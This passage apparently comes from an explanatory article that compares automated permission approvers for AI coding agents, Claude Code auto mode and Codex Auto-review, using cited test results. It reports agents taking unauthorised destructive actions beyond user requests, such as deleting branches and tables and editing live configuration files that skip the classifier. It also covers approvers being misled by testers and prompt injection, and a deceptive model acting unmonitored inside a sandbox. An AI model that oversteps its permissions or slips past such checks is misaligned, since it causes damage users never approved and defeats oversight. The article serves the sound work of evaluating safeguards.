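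Trajectory Labs used its own browser tools for both products, so the test excluded the protections in Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser extensions. It also excluded a newer version of Auto-review that OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published the results. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which doesn't appear in the results, so attacks adapted to the tested models might succeed more often.

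### Independent tests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), an independent test, found a far higher miss rate for unauthorised actions. Weng cites it as evidence that automated approvers are also imperfect. The researchers wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. They varied how precisely each request was worded, how many targets it covered and whether it affected production. They also placed forbidden targets close to permitted ones, for example by giving another user's branch a similar name.

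The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond the request.

| Actions | Unauthorised actions missed | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the classifier checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 project file edits, which skip the classifier | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

In this test, the project contained files that recorded live jobs and stored objects, so changing a file could do the same damage as running a command. The agent often edited those files because it couldn't find the expected command in the test environment. This may happen less often in real work, but a company that keeps live configuration in a project folder should still require an approval prompt before the agent edits it.

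The 81% and Anthropic's 17% are compatible because Ji and colleagues deliberately tested the boundary of what the agent was permitted to do, while Anthropic collected mistakes from real work. Ji and colleagues used an early version of auto mode and simulated systems, and an AI judge labelled the actions. A person agreed with the judge on 44 of 50 actions.

Even so, a 70.3% miss rate on actions the classifier checked is a serious weakness. It fits Anthropic's finding that the classifier has trouble determining which actions the user's words cover. More precise requests didn't clearly reduce the misses. Auto mode raised the share of tasks the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

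A user can also ask for a command without knowing what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean`, which deletes temporary files in one project and source code in another because a file in each project defines what the command does. An approver that reads only the conversation and the command can't distinguish the two cases. In one of the paper's tests, the user requested a database migration with `make migrate`. Auto mode allowed the command, which also deleted three tables.

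Wu and colleagues built an alternative called Caper. It runs each command in a sealed environment, gives an approver model a short report of the effects, and then keeps or reverses the changes. They compared it with auto mode inside Claude Code, using the same agent and approver model for both.

| Test | Tasks that ended in harm with auto mode | With Caper |
|---|---|---|
| 682 shell tasks with various dangers | 14.8% | 10.0% |
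| 102 tasks with the danger hidden inside a tool | 62.7% | 6.9% |

Wu and colleagues designed the second test around the problem Caper solves. They also ran auto mode's classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the figures don't measure auto mode as Anthropic supplies it.

A stricter approver wouldn't solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues gave their approver the full conversation but no report of effects, it blocked 61.8% of harmless commands that looked identical to the dangerous ones, compared with 1.0% when it had the report. The 15 models that Kodathala and colleagues tested as approvers also did much better when they saw the real action. Caper's trial runs have limits, though. Nobody can reverse an email or a payment, so Caper disables the network during the trial, and a program could still behave differently when it runs again later.

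### Codex Auto-review

Codex works inside a sandbox and asks for approval to act outside it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second Codex agent that answers these requests in place of the user, while the sandbox's limits stay the same.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
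| What the approver receives | User's messages and tool calls | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and tool outputs |
| After repeated refusals | Asks the user after 3 in a row or 20 in total | Stops the agent's turn after 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

Auto-review sees tool outputs, which let it check where the agent found a job number but also expose it to text an attacker may have written. It can also look up missing facts but rarely does. If it refuses an action the user wants, the user can approve that exact action for one retry. Auto-review then reviews the action again and can still refuse it.

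Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the use of Auto-review at OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Auto-review handled the other 720 and refused 7. Codex then found a safer route in 4 of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times.

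Auto-review approved 99.1% of requests in a sample that OpenAI compared with users' own approvals. This rate shows that Auto-review rarely obstructs users' work, but it is weak evidence of safety because people approve nearly everything.

On synthetic tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of three serious kinds of prompt injection. The injection figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, although the company considers most of the additional misses minor. Anthropic's classifier caught 83% of a small set of real cases, but the difference in tests means these figures don't show that Auto-review is better. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands.

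### Current default settings

Auto mode began as an optional preview for Claude Team users. It became the default on most individual and team plans in August 2026. In Claude Code 2.1.283 and later, it is the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. Administrators can set another default or disable auto mode.

A project's own settings can't switch auto mode on, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that the following week auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators will receive an email before the default changes for their organisations.

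Codex has been more cautious, and in May 2026 it sent approval requests to the user by default (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent*). A release in August added a command-line option that sends those requests to Auto-review (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*), so users apparently still had to choose Auto-review themselves.

### Whether a model should replace the person

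The case for an automated approver is strongest for routine work. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, the classifier's catch rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer, while people's fell. A model is also fast. The approver in Wu and colleagues' tests typically took about three seconds, and nobody had to stop working to wait for it. A developer that finds a fault can correct the approver for every user and rerun the same tests, which would be much easier than retraining thousands of tired reviewers.

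But the approver can make the same mistakes as the agent. In Ji and colleagues' test, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model Anthropic had reported using for the classifier. Two copies of a model may well misread an ambiguous phrase in the same way. An approver from another developer might make different mistakes, but the tests here don't show how much that would help. A fault in a widely used approver also affects all its users at once, whereas human approvers will overlook different things.

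A model that deliberately hides its aims remains the hardest case for both human and AI approvers. Trębacz and colleagues warn that such a model could act inside the sandbox, where Auto-review never checks its actions, and recommend separate monitoring that covers the model's reasoning as well.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a model approves an action than when a known person does. If the classifier approves a deletion, the blame might fall on Maya for keeping the default setting, on her employer for allowing it, or on Anthropic for the classifier's mistake. Green's objection to blaming junior staff for a system they didn't choose would apply to Maya too. A company should decide who is responsible for automated approvals before it starts using them, and give that person the power to change the rules.

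The comparison also depends on how carefully the person would have reviewed the action. Anthropic recommends auto mode over switching off permission checks, but writes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. None of these tests compared the classifier with such a person. A miss rate that is tolerable for routine commands could be disastrous for changes to a production database, and Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes like these.

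A company can use both human and AI approvers. Claude Code consults the classifier only after applying any rules that require asking a person, so the company can have a named engineer approve every production deployment and leave routine commands to the classifier.
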